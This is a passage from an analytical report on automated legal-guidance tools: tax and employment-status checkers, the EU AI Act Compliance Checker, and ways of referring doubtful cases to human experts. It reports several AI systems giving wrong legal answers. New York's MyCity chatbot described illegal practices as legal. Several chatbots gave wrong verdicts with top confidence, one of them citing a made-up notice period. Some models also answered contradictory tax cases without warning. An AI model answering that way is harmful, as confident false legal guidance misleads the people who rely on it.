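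The percentages apply to these four topics, which Cauble chose because the guidance was likely to mislead. The participants were also better educated than the general population and were paid $3 to read about somebody else's taxes. People with their own money at stake might read more carefully or ask someone.

Blank and Osofsky want agencies to publish the complete decision tree behind each tool, and Cauble supports the idea. A user in Alice's position could then see the warning about doctors' advice however they answered the earlier questions. But the refrigerator case suggests that the extra detail will confuse some people.

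Taxpayers who pay a professional may still get advice based on the IRS's simplified explanations. Cauble (2025) reports on a survey in which 143 tax return preparers said which sources they would consult for a client's question. Without prompting, 59% mentioned informal IRS guidance or the IRS website. But when asked specifically about IRS publications, 82% said they typically use them along with other sources, and only 4% said they use them without seeking guidance elsewhere.

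### What a misled user can do

In US tax law, users bear most of the risk of wrong guidance because the tool's answers do not bind the IRS. If the graduate deducts the cost of the MBA and the IRS audits the return, the graduate will owe the unpaid tax with interest and possibly a penalty.

Taxpayers who relied on the tax assistant may have difficulty using the defences against the penalty. A taxpayer accused of negligence can argue that there was a "reasonable basis" for the deduction, but must cite a source from a fixed list of legal authorities, which does not include the tool. A broader defence covers taxpayers who acted with "reasonable cause" and in "good faith". Cauble thinks that relying on informal guidance can support this defence but is not decisive. In one case the Tax Court rejected this defence from a lawyer who had relied on the instructions for a tax form.

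The IRS must also cancel a penalty that results from its own incorrect written advice, if the taxpayer asked for that advice in writing and supplied accurate information. The tax assistant excludes this protection in a disclaimer that cites section 6404(f) of the tax code but doesn't mention penalties, so few users are likely to understand it. They can at least print a record of their answers and the result, which may help with the good-faith defence.

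Users who pay too much may not get their money back. The swimmer's parents might never discover that the scholarship was tax-free. If they discover it after the deadline for amending the return, their reliance on the tool is unlikely to get them more time. In Cauble's survey, between 52% and 56% of the participants who considered this kind of case expected Alice to get extra time.

When someone uses the tool also matters. Someone who has already paid for an MBA and is filing a tax return mostly ends up owing what they owed anyway, plus interest and perhaps a penalty, but someone who enrols because of the tool's answer may be stuck with a degree they can't afford.

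Taxpayers can generally rely on a letter ruling from the IRS. To get one, a taxpayer pays a fee, describes the transaction and makes a legal argument for its treatment. The ruling protects the taxpayer only if they disclosed all the relevant facts. Cauble points out that users of the tax assistant cannot meet this condition, because they can disclose only what the tool asks about.

Blank and Osofsky propose that people who reasonably rely on an automated tool should be able to cite that reliance as a defence against penalties. They would also make the tool's fixed statements, which do not depend on the user's answers, binding on the agency. Cauble sympathises with people who relied on official guidance in good faith but doubts that a mistake in it should let anyone pay less tax than the law requires. The penalty defence seems the easier reform to justify, since the user would still pay the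 tax.

### The European Commission's Compliance Checker

The evidence for the EU AI Act is much more limited. The US law firm ZwillGen tried the European Commission's Compliance Checker, a questionnaire offered alongside the AI Act Service Desk. ZwillGen's *The EU's AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025) praises its clear steps, definite results and links to the relevant articles. These features mainly help users who already understand their product and how the Act describes it.

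Users of the checker have to identify their own role, such as provider or deployer. ZwillGen says its clients need the most help with this, especially when several companies contribute to a product or one company has two roles. If our recruitment firm adapts another company's language model and sells the result under its own name, it has to work out its role before it can use the checker to find its duties.

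Users must also say whether they have a general-purpose AI model or an AI system. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks and serve as the basis for many products, and its provider has separate duties under the Act. A chatbot built on such a model is a system. ZwillGen notes that the checker did not direct users to the Commission's guidelines on recognising a general-purpose model, which rely on the computing power involved.

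Users who are unsure whether the Act covers their product see five boxes taken from the legal definition of an AI system. ZwillGen's tester ticked three, and the checker apparently treated the product as outside the definition, so it seems that users must tick all five for a product to count as covered. Someone who is unsure whether their software has enough "autonomy" could therefore leave one box empty and get a result that the Act doesn't apply. Under the legal definition, an AI system "may exhibit" adaptiveness after deployment but doesn't have to. If one of the boxes requires adaptiveness, the checker's definition is narrower than the law's and will wrongly clear some products.

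The help text does not always settle such doubts, because much of it repeats the official wording, but some pop-ups give concrete examples, such as types of data scraping that the Act permits. ZwillGen advises companies to treat the checker as a starting point and to consult a lawyer, especially about high-risk tools.

This was a trial by one firm, ZwillGen, which did not compare the checker's results with expert classifications of a set of products. ZwillGen also sells legal advice, so it has an interest in recommending lawyers. But anyone can repeat the test with the five boxes, and the firm describes the problems specifically enough for the Commission to fix them.

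The firm last updated its article in March 2026. In April, the European Commission still described its *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* as a beta version and invited feedback. The amendments followed in July, so we cannot tell from the trial whether the checker now includes the two new prohibitions or the narrower definition of a safety component.

### A tool that sometimes gives no answer

The UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), takes a different approach to doubtful cases. Its Check Employment Status for Tax tool (CEST) helps determine whether a contractor who works through their own company should pay tax like an employee under rules known as IR35. CEST can classify a contract as "inside" or "outside" IR35, or return no determination.

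HMRC's IR35 tool often gives no determination. Clarkslegal's *IR35* reports HMRC's figures for the year to 24 November 2020, when the tool produced 975,416 results. Of these, 52% were outside the rules, 29% were inside and 19% were undetermined. The undetermined share was still around 20% when Donnelly (2025) reported in *IR35* that use of the tool had dropped by more than 70%.

The exact numbers may not be reliable. Taxation's *CEST tool fails to determine status of 210,000 contractors* (2021) covers a period that starts on the same date and runs six months longer, yet it lists fewer "outside" results (499,974 compared with 505,598). Either HMRC revised its data or one of the reports contains a mistake. The title is also misleading, because the figures count uses of the tool, not contractors. A recruiter quoted by the contractor insurance firm Kingsbridge remembers running CEST from five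 locations for a single company.

HMRC says that the tool returns "undetermined" in finely balanced cases and refers users to its detailed guidance. "Undetermined" is the right answer when a case really is finely balanced, so the figure is not proof of failure, though critics treat it as such. A tool could easily achieve a lower rate of "undetermined" results by guessing. The result also warns users that they need more help, which the IRS tool failed to do for the car salesman.

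But not every undetermined result comes from a hard case. According to Bird & Bird's *Spot the Difference*, users complained that several questions were ambiguous or poorly explained. The law firm also notes that CEST did not reflect important court decisions from 2022 and 2024. This omission could also affect the other 80% of results, and users who get those results receive no warning.

HMRC revised its CEST tool in April 2025. CoComply's *What if HMRC's CEST tool is unable to make an IR35 determination?* claims that only the interface changed and that the logic still follows HMRC's pre-2022 view of the law. It contrasts this with a May 2026 tribunal decision in which HMRC lost a claim for £584,000. The tribunal held that someone can be self-employed even if the client has control over the work and the two sides have obligations to each other. CoComply is a compliance vendor with a commercial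 interest in the tool's weaknesses, but if its claim is right, CEST may be giving some contractors a definite answer that a tribunal would reject.

HMRC offers users more protection than the IRS does. It says it will stand by CEST's result if the user gave accurate information and followed HMRC's guidance. Users are still responsible for understanding the questions. *Are you completing the CEST tool correctly?* (2025), a guide from a British tax charity's Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), warns that the result may be unreliable if someone misreads a question or makes assumptions that don't match how they work day to day.

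### A chatbot that writes its own answers

The tools discussed so far use answers that people wrote or approved in advance. The US officials told Blank and Osofsky that they did not let software compose its own guidance because the information had to be correct. New York City did let software compose answers in MyCity, a language-model chatbot it launched in 2023 for business owners' questions. In March 2024, the news organisation The Markup tested the chatbot and found that it described illegal practices as legal. The chatbot said, for example, that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers and that employers could take a share of their workers' tips.

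The IRS's tax assistant mostly applied a generally correct rule to someone it did not fit, while MyCity got basic rules wrong for everyone. A specialist reading MyCity's answers would have spotted the errors immediately, but nobody had to approve the answers before users saw them. The Markup's test does not give an error rate either, since its reporters chose the questions.

Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that a draft city rule from October would require businesses to tell customers when they are using an automated system and to let them speak to a person instead. The systems would also have to avoid giving irrelevant or incorrect information. The rule would cover customer service by businesses, not legal guidance from the city itself.

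## What happens when practitioners classify AI systems themselves

Two research teams have studied people using a rule-based tool to classify AI systems under the AI Act. A team at Delft University of Technology scored some of the answers, but it had only 16 participants and used a draft of the law. Schnitzer and colleagues followed 78 practitioners and used the adopted text, but they measured confidence and behaviour, not whether the classifications were correct. Neither study establishes how often companies misclassify their own products. The studies are more useful for identifying which questions people get stuck on and what they do then.

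### A decision tree for lawyers and non-lawyers

In the master's thesis *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework* (2023), Hanif turned a May 2023 draft of the Act into a decision tree of 20 yes-or-no questions, with feedback from legal experts. Two articles by Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, *Tough Decisions?* and *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (2024), report the same experiment as the thesis, so the three count as one piece of evidence.

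The 16 participants all worked in AI-related fields, most of them in the Netherlands. Seven were legal academics who already knew the draft Act. The other nine had technical or other non-legal backgrounds, and only one of them knew the Act.

Each participant read one-sentence descriptions of eight AI systems and sorted them into four categories: prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk (transparency duties only) and minimal-risk. They classified the first four systems with only the relevant articles of the draft, and the other four with the tree. Hanif rotated the systems so that eight people classified each one with the tree and eight without it.

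Four of the systems were "obvious" cases: a spam filter, a chatbot, software that recognises patients' emotions, and remote biometric identification of political protesters. They were obvious because the draft or other EU material more or less gives the answer, and Hanif scored accuracy only on these four. The other four are considered difficult in the literature, such as a device that detects a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep them driving.

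| Measure | Legal, without tree | Legal, with tree | Non-legal, without tree | Non-legal, with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, obvious cases | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 11 of 14 (78.6%) | 11 of 18 (61.1%) | 12 of 18 (66.7%) |
| Mean time per case | 76 seconds | 133 seconds | 110 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Agreement, obvious cases | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement, difficult cases | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.03 |

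Each group gave one more correct answer with the tree, though the abstract of *Tough Decisions?* claims that the tree lets people without a legal background improve their accuracy "considerably". If we pool the groups and treat the answers as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the tree's effect runs from about 16 percentage points worse to 29 points better. Because of the rotation, four participants also saw all their obvious cases in the same half of the session, so the comparison is partly between different people.

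The effect on speed is clearer. All seven legal participants took longer with the tree, although one who spent over 26 minutes on four cases inflates their average. Seven of the nine others were faster. Everyone used the tree second, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but not why the legal participants slowed down. Hanif and colleagues suggest that people who knew the draft had been classifying by intuition, which is quicker than answering a series of questions. A difference of half a minute matters little to a company that could be fined for a wrong classification.

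The agreement figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before they draw even tentative conclusions, and both groups scored well below that. With the tree, the non-legal participants agreed more on the obvious cases, but both groups agreed less on the difficult ones.

### How one early question misled people

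The patient-emotion software was high-risk under the draft. Of the non-legal participants, three out of four classified it correctly from the legal text alone, but only one out of five did so with the tree. These numbers are very small, but the tree's design is a plausible explanation. Its first question is whether the system could cause significant harm to fundamental rights or EU values. Several participants answered no because they thought software meant to help patients would not cause such harm. They were then taken directly to the transparency questions, skipping every question about high-risk uses.

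A wrong "yes" at this point can be much less harmful than a wrong "no". One legal participant answered yes for the spam filter because of data protection concerns, then worked through the remaining questions and still reached the correct result. Users who see no harm never reach the specific questions that might correct them, so a broad question about harm is a bad way to start. A tool that starts with the Act's lists of uses avoids this problem.

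Participants disagreed over the same question when they classified a social robot that records the behaviour of autistic children to support their treatment. Working from the text, most participants called it high-risk. With the tree, most answers were either "prohibited", from participants who saw the children as a vulnerable group, or "limited-risk", from those who saw no significant harm.

Personal views affected the answers too. One participant, who worked on the ethics of autonomous vehicles, believed that all AI systems pose significant risks and classified automatic speech transcription as prohibited.

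In interviews afterwards, all 16 participants said the tree was helpful. Many liked its structure, and some found it easier to follow than the legal text. But they agreed less on the difficult cases when they had the tree, so users' approval is weak evidence that a tool gives the right answers. Two participants, one a legal academic, said the results would still need checking with legal experts.

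The experiment also provides little evidence about tools for the current law. Hanif and colleagues note that the tree would need the Article 6(3) exemption, new questions for the revised Annex III, and a separate branch for general-purpose AI. The one-sentence descriptions were another weakness. Participants said they needed more information about a system's purpose, data and output, which someone classifying their own product would usually have.

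### Practitioners with their own products

Schnitzer and colleagues avoided that weakness by asking employees of one global company to classify AI systems from their own work. The company has more than 100,000 staff, and all three researchers list Siemens as an affiliation. Their questionnaire resembles Hanif's tree but has no general question about harm.

In the first phase, 11 practitioners shared their screens while at least two members of the team watched. Their systems included software that detects fights in train carriages, a cybersecurity chatbot and a program that estimates voltages in local power grids. Ten of the 11 later rated statements about the experience. Half of those who rated the one about confidence, at most five people, agreed that they felt confident using the tool as a self-service aid.

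The team then improved the tool, and 67 other employees used it alone after a short tutorial. The software recorded how long they spent on each question and which help buttons they clicked. The buttons opened explanations of legal terms, examples of classified systems, links to the Act, and an expert's contact details. In a questionnaire afterwards, 21 of the 67 said they had difficulty with particular questions.

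Nine of them named the same question, whether EU product law requires a third-party conformity assessment. To answer it, users must know whether any of about 20 laws covers their product, and then whether that law requires an outside assessor for this type of product. Each law has its own scope, product definitions and procedures, and Schnitzer and colleagues consider this more than most practitioners can reasonably know. A specialist in product regulation could often answer the question quickly if the user described the product well.

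The term "safety component" caused trouble in the observed sessions because the AI Act and the EU's machinery regulation defined it differently. An engineer who knew the term from machinery law could apply the wrong definition without noticing. The AI Act's definition was also vague, and there were no court decisions to clarify it. The 2026 amendments have since changed that definition, which may settle some of these doubts, but engineers who learned the term elsewhere can still make the same mistake.

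Several participants misread the question about prohibited practices, considering what somebody might do with their system instead of what it was intended to do. For example, the product owner of the software that detects fights on trains could imagine an operator using the cameras to identify protesters, and tick a prohibited practice that has nothing to do with the product. Schnitzer and colleagues blame the wording of Article 5, which focuses on actions and their outcomes, while Article 6 focuses on the characteristics of the system.

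A questionnaire can reduce this confusion by repeating "intended" in every option. But that wording would be wrong for the two prohibitions added in 2026, which a provider can also violate through output that is foreseeable but not intended. So users now have to ignore hypothetical misuse for some prohibitions and consider it for others.

Practitioners also had trouble with simpler terms. They were unsure what counts as "direct interaction" with a person, and one of Hanif's legal participants had the same problem, classifying the spam filter as limited-risk because it "interacts" with its user. Some also struggled with the definition of an AI system, though the European Commission published guidance on it in February 2025, after the team had finished collecting data. Products that were unfinished or had many functions were harder to classify confidently, so the team made users describe the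 system's inputs, outputs and intended users before they started.

Several practitioners misinterpreted terms and so misclassified their systems, but the researchers give no error rate. They conclude that the tool's explanations and examples lead to more consistent classifications. This is plausible, but the study did not test it, since no comparison group used the tool without them.

### Why so few people opened the expert's contact details

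Only six of the 67 people who worked alone (9%) opened the expert's contact details. But the statement that an expert contact was helpful had the highest interpolated median in the questionnaire (a median adjusted for how answers cluster around it). The share of users who agreed with the statement was lower than its top rating would suggest, so some rated the contact very highly while others were neutral or disagreed.

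The six clicks are an imperfect measure of who sought help. The log doesn't show whether those six people then wrote to the expert, and other users could have phoned a colleague in the legal department without clicking the button.

Schnitzer and colleagues think an expert is very valuable to people who need one and unimportant to everyone else. This would mean most cases were easy, which fits the 46 users who did not report difficulty with particular questions, but it can't fully explain why so few people opened the contact details. Only six people did, so at least 15 of the 21 users who had difficulty did not. Some of them probably found what they needed in the explanations and examples, the most popular forms of help, and others may have guessed. The team linked each user's clicks to their questionnaire, so it could check what these users opened instead, but the paper reports only totals.

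Some users may have needed help without knowing it. The engineer who applies the machinery definition of "safety component" has no reason to ask for help. Cauble's tax survey makes this more plausible, because it included participants who were confident but mistaken. The company's data can't confirm it, because nobody established the correct answers. A specialist could still classify the 67 systems, at least roughly, from users' descriptions. If the people who reported no difficulty had made many mistakes, the claim that "most cases were easy" would be much weaker.

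Asking an expert also takes more effort than reading a definition. The definition appears immediately, while the user has to wait for the expert to reply and may feel foolish for asking. In the first phase, some participants asked the researchers for clarification when they were already on the call, which suggests that effort matters. But those participants used an earlier version of the tool, so they may have had more to ask about. A fairer test would offer the same expert to two random groups, one by live chat and the other by email. A large difference in use would suggest that effort was the obstacle.

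The existing data show that not everyone who skipped the expert found the questions easy. They can't show how many of the rest were unaware of a problem and how many decided that asking was too much trouble. This matters because a faster help desk would help only the second group.

Schnitzer and colleagues recommend an official catalogue of classified examples, with reasons for each step, partly because users opened the examples more often than any other form of help. The European Commission has moved in this direction with *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a web page that accompanies the draft guidelines and gives summaries and practical examples of systems that are in and out of scope. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons calls the draft a "living repository" of examples and expects dialogue with the authorities to settle the remaining ambiguities. Examples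 should help people whose products resemble them. The dialogue depends on companies asking about doubtful cases, but most of the 21 employees who reported difficulty never opened the contact details of an expert at their own company.

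## Ways to combine a tool with an expert, and when to refer a case

One way to involve an expert is to put their contact details behind a help button. There are at least six other ways, which differ mainly in how many cases the expert sees and who picks them.

### Specialists write and test the rules

A specialist can do all the work before launch and never see a user's case. Lauritsen and Steenhuis (2019), in *Substantive Legal Software Quality*, describe how this should work. Both have built legal software, Steenhuis at a legal aid organisation in Boston. The specialist writes each rule as an if-then sentence in plain English, and a developer turns the sentences into code. The team then prepares sets of test answers for which it knows the right result, and reruns them whenever somebody changes the tool. For the recruitment firm's file sorter, one set would include the answer that the sorted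 files feed a ranking module, and the test would fail if the tool still classified the sorter as exempt.

Most of the cost comes at the start and is spread across all later users. But Lauritsen and Steenhuis report that budgets often leave out maintenance, and that testing is often the least rewarding part of the job and sometimes unpaid.

The typical failure is a mistake in translating law into code. Specialists struggle to verify rules in unfamiliar code, and developers struggle to explain how the program works. A flowchart may not help, because one with hundreds of paths is often harder to read than the code. Lauritsen and Steenhuis prefer to keep the legal rules outside the program, for example in a spreadsheet that the specialist can check and the tool reads directly.

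Automated tests mostly catch errors that the author has already thought of and errors that later changes introduce. They would miss a case like Fuller's army truck, because nobody would have thought to write a test for it. Lauritsen and Steenhuis therefore also want tests with real users, and they suggest that a tool explain the effect of each important answer as soon as the user gives it. A user may then notice that the tool is relying on something they never said. This advice comes from experience rather than measurement, and Lauritsen and Steenhuis admit they don't know whether poor quality is a big problem.

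### A person confirms the facts

In a hybrid tool, a person can check the facts that the language model proposes before the fixed rules run. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool for the AI Act, in which a person can keep, change or reject each proposed fact.

This takes a few minutes per case, and an engineer can do much of it if the facts are in ordinary language. Its main weakness is that it can miss facts that aren't on the list. Someone who sees "sorts CVs by file type: yes" will correctly confirm it, but may not think to add that another module ranks the candidates. People may also click "confirm" without reading.

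### The user asks, or the tool flags the case

With optional help, a user who is unsure how to answer a question describes the product to the specialist and waits for a reply. This takes little of the specialist's time because they work only on the cases that users send in. It fails when users who need help don't ask for it, as may have happened in the study by Schnitzer and colleagues.

A tool can flag cases for referral so that the user doesn't have to decide when to consult a specialist. The drafters can mark certain combinations of answers as doubtful, as HMRC does with its "undetermined" results. A language-model tool can flag a case if its stated confidence is low or if two models give different answers. The specialist then receives the user's answers and takes over the case.

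When a tool flags cases for an expert, the cost of review depends on the number of flags, including false alarms. This approach typically fails when the tool gives a wrong answer with high confidence, because the answer isn't flagged and reaches the user without expert review. An operator can also waste a correct flag by only advising the user to find a lawyer.

### A specialist checks the answers

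A specialist can review every answer before it goes out, as supervisors do with Caddy, an AI assistant for advisers at the British charity Citizens Advice. The specialist reads the question and the draft answer, then approves, corrects or rejects the draft. The specialist's workload grows with every query, and users have to wait. The typical failure is over-reliance, which later experiments measure. A busy reviewer approves a plausible but wrong answer to a question they would have got right on their own.

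Checking a sample of sessions afterwards takes much less expert time. A specialist might draw some at random each month, work out the right answers and correct the rules that produced wrong ones. The workload stays the same however many people use the tool, but the correction arrives after the user has acted. Small samples also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one user in 200, a random sample of 100 sessions has a 61% chance of missing it. Sampling still gives the operator an estimate of the tool's error rate, which it needs to decide sensibly about the other arrangements.

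The most expensive option is to have a specialist answer independently. The specialist receives only the facts and records an answer before comparing it with the tool's, so the tool can't influence that answer. A second specialist settles any disagreement. The tool and the first specialist may still both be wrong, for instance because they rely on the same mistaken guidance or lack the same fact.

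In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), two researchers and a language model classified 138 uses of AI under the AI Act and agreed on 85% of them. A compliance expert reviewed only the rest, so an error the researchers shared with the model would have gone unnoticed.

### When a referral is worth its cost

A referral makes sense if it prevents a larger loss than it costs. Let p be the probability that the tool's answer is wrong, q the probability that the specialist's answer would be wrong, L the loss from a wrong answer and c the cost of the review, including the delay. The operator should refer the case when

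(p − q)L > c

Suppose a review costs €300 and a wrong classification costs €10,000. The review is worth paying for if the specialist lowers the chance of error by more than three percentage points. If the tool has a 40% chance of being wrong and the specialist 38%, the case isn't worth referring. A case where those chances are 10% and 2% is a better use of the specialist's time, even though the tool is far more reliable on it.

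*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to photographs of the retina, which doctors use to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes. The study ranked the images by the estimated difference between human and algorithmic error. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm alone about 4%, but dividing the images between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images. Leaving the easier images to the algorithm also freed doctors' time, so several doctors could look at each remaining image. A legal service could similarly give a specialist more time for each referred case.

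The formula uses a single L, but mistakes in different directions rarely cost the same. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) includes this difference in a cost estimate for US income tax. Overstating the tax costs the amount overpaid. A large understatement costs a 20% penalty on the shortfall, and a small one costs nothing. If the tool declines to answer, the cost is $270, the amount the average American spends on filing taxes.

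They tested their systems on 100 invented cases from a benchmark called SARA. In the cheapest system, GPT-5 translated the facts into code, and hand-written rules calculated the tax. It got 86 cases right, got 9 wrong and declined 5, at an average cost of $15.78. The team then had the system answer each case twice and decline if the answers differed. Errors fell to 6, but declined cases rose to 10 and the average cost rose to $29.28.

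The increase of $13.50 per case equals the cost of five more refusals. Under this formula, then, the three errors the second check prevented saved no money, presumably because they were small understatements. The same kind of check was more useful with a weaker system. When DeepSeek-R1 calculated the tax directly, it cut the average cost from about $304 to $94, though the first figure is very uncertain. The estimates also assume that the professional who takes over never makes a mistake.

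Jurayj and colleagues imagine an operator that pays for its users' losses, but most operators don't. The IRS, for example, bears none of the cost when its tax assistant misleads someone about an MBA, but it would have to pay for the specialist. An operator that counts only its own costs will therefore refer too few cases.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tool receives 1,000 queries, of which 150 are hard. It gets 5% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones wrong, so the expected number of errors is 850 × 0.05 + 150 × 0.40 = 102.5.

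Suppose the tool flags 70% of the hard cases and 10% of the easy ones. This sends 105 hard and 85 easy cases to a specialist, who errs on 5% of them:

- the 190 flagged cases leave 9.5 errors
- the 765 easy cases without a flag leave 38.25
- the 45 hard cases without a flag leave 18

The total is 65.75. All of the improvement comes from the 105 hard cases. The specialist is no better than the tool on the easy ones, so those 85 referrals fail the formula's test whatever the price of a referral.

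The alternative is to review every answer. Let e be the tool's error rate, d the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and f the share of its right answers that they spoil. The error rate after review is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term covers errors that survive the review, and the second covers those the review creates. Here e is 10.25%. If reviewers correct 60% of the errors and introduce no new ones, 41 errors remain per 1,000 cases. If they rush and correct only 30%, 71.75 remain.

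| Arrangement | Cases the specialist sees | Expected errors left |
|---|---|---|
| No specialist | 0 | 102.5 |
| 190 cases picked at random | 190 | 92.5 |
| 190 cases flagged by the tool | 190 | 65.75 |
| All 150 hard cases and 40 easy ones | 190 | 50 |
| Every answer, careful review | 1,000 | 41 |
| Every answer, hasty review | 1,000 | 71.75 |

Hastily reviewing every case leaves more errors than reviewing only the cases picked out by the imperfect flag, and it takes more than five times as many reviews. Reviewing everything leaves fewer errors only if reviewers correct more than about 36% of the errors they see. Even when reviewers are careful, reviewing every case takes 810 extra reviews to prevent about 25 more errors, or 33 reviews per error. That may be reasonable for decisions about someone's housing, but would be hard to justify for a filing deadline.

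Spoiled answers matter more as tools improve, because reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. In this example, hasty reviewers do more harm than good if they spoil over 3.4% of the right answers. If the tool erred on only 2% of queries, the limit would be about 0.6%.

The most doubtful assumption is that the specialist errs on only 5% of hard cases. If that figure were 20%, the flag would leave 81.5 errors. A specialist can solve the cases that are hard because the tool is weak, but other cases are hard because the law is unsettled. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) treats dissent among appellate judges as the sign of a hard legal question. On such a question, a specialist can explain the risk and help the firm document its reasoning, but may be no better than the tool at predicting what a court will decide.

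### Learning to defer

The formula needs p and q for each case, which nobody knows in advance. Learning to defer is a machine-learning method that estimates from past cases whether the model or a human expert is more likely to be right.

An approach from 1957 lets a classifier decline cases it is too uncertain about, but does not account for how well the person who receives them will do. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras et al., 2017) instead trains the model to improve the final decisions of the whole system, including those the human makes. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a theoretically sound training procedure, which needs past cases with both the right answer and the expert's answer. The model can choose "defer" instead of an answer, and training raises the score of "defer" on cases the expert got right.

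In theory, the best policy is to defer if

P(expert is right | case) ≥ P(model's most likely answer is right | case)

This is the referral rule when review is free, since it sends the expert every case in which q is no greater than p. The expert may also do better than the data suggest a model could, because they have information the model lacks. For example, a specialist can phone the firm and ask what happens to the sorted files.

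Experts' accuracy also changes during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick's system tracks whether the expert's recent decisions were right and sends the expert fewer cases when they are doing badly. It beat ordinary learning to defer on everyday images, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts in these tests were simulated.

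The method would be difficult to use for the AI Act. It must be trained on many cases with known answers, and no court has ruled on the high-risk rules, which don't apply yet. Mou and colleagues' version also needs quick feedback on the expert's decisions, but a lawyer who classifies a product may wait years to learn whether an authority agrees, or never find out. The method is more realistic for a service that handles thousands of similar tax or benefits questions.

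### Can a tool recognise a hard case?

Without such training data, the tool has to rely on signs of uncertainty in its own output, and there is some evidence that language models produce useful ones. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compares models' answers on court opinions with those of three human annotators. Every model chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they agreed, and most often when all three differed. But for most models, the most common disagreement with an annotator was choosing this option on a question the annotator had answered, so using it to refer cases would also produce false alarms.

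Models often fail to detect that the right answer is missing. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested models on 5,314 questions in which they read a passage from a US court opinion and pick the holding (the legal ruling) for which the opinion cites an earlier case. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one, so the right choice was "none of these". Six generative models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these questions. Jev, a system that returns probabilities instead of text, was the most cautious and did so in 30%, but it also picked no holding in 26% of the questions that had a correct one.

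Demir then combined two models and accepted an answer only if both gave it. With the best generative model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, this cut wrong citations from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. When Demir counted them equally, one cheap model did about as well as any combination. When a wrong citation counted ten times as much, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half of the questions to a person. Demir knows of no estimate of the real ratio in legal research.

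How a developer asks a model to flag doubtful cases also affects how many it catches. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, inserted contradictions into SARA tax cases, such as a couple who file both jointly and separately in the same year. The four most accurate of six models declined at most 15% of these cases, and in 63% to 76% they returned the answer to the original case without warning. When asked only to check the facts, the same models caught 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Using this check as a filter lowered accuracy on sound cases by at most about five percentage points.

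The check was much less useful for missing facts. It flagged missing facts in 80% of the sound cases, often because the descriptions left out details that a strict reader could ask for. A tool that referred all of those cases would barely reduce the specialist's work. Contradictions are easier to spot when they don't depend on the law. The models caught nearly all conflicts over filing status, but only 30% to 59% of those between having a child and having "no dependents". Both statements can be true if the child doesn't meet the legal tests for a dependent.

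### Wrong answers with high confidence

The simplest flag is a low confidence score, which a developer can get by asking the model how sure it is. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested this flag in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* In early 2026 they gave 60 short cases, mostly on Indian contract law, to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Perplexity and Meta AI. They asked each chatbot for a verdict, the legal authority for it and a confidence score from 1 to 10. They counted a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 as a "high-confidence error".

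| Chatbot | Wrong verdicts | Of these, confidence 9 or 10 | High-confidence errors as a share of all 60 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 15.0% |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 31.7% |

A service that referred every case with a confidence below 9 would have caught three of ChatGPT's seven errors, five of Perplexity's fourteen and none of Meta AI's. It might have caught more with a different prompt. The prompt told the chatbots to answer as a judge of India's Supreme Court and give a definitive verdict, which the researchers acknowledge could have raised the chatbots' confidence.

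Some errors concerned recent changes in the law. A 2018 amendment requires a buyer to give a seller at least 30 days' notice before hiring someone else to perform the contract at the seller's expense. Perplexity's answer gave a made-up period of seven days. In another case, the courts had not settled whether the amendment applied to older contracts, but Meta AI's answer treated the question as settled and gave a confidence score of 10. A specialist would have flagged that question, whichever answer they preferred.

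John and colleagues suspect that older judgments outweigh newer statutes in the chatbots' output, but their data support this only weakly. Each chatbot got just one fewer case right among the ten on the amendment and related law than among the ten on damages and contract terms.

The study can't show whether students know when legal AI is wrong, which is also part of the title's question, because the researchers surveyed 380 Indian law students about their habits and never showed them the chatbots' answers. About 79% said they had seen an invented court case in an AI answer. Those who had seen this several times rated how often they check citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had.

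John and colleagues suggest that bad experiences make students more careful. Being careful could equally lead to more bad experiences, since students who check more citations will find more fake ones. If so, some of the 80 students who reported no invented cases had missed them. A better test would give students a mix of right and wrong answers and count how many errors they catch.

### An agent that escalates bad scores instead of doubtful ones

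*An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes ComplianceAgent, a Canadian system that refers some cases to a human reviewer. A language model reads a text, such as a policy statement, and scores its legal compliance from 0 to 1. A score above 0.80 ends the process. Otherwise, the model rewrites the text up to three times, scoring each new version before any further rewrite. If the last recorded score is still 0.80 or lower, the model writes a case summary for the reviewer. Cases scoring below 0.40 get high priority.

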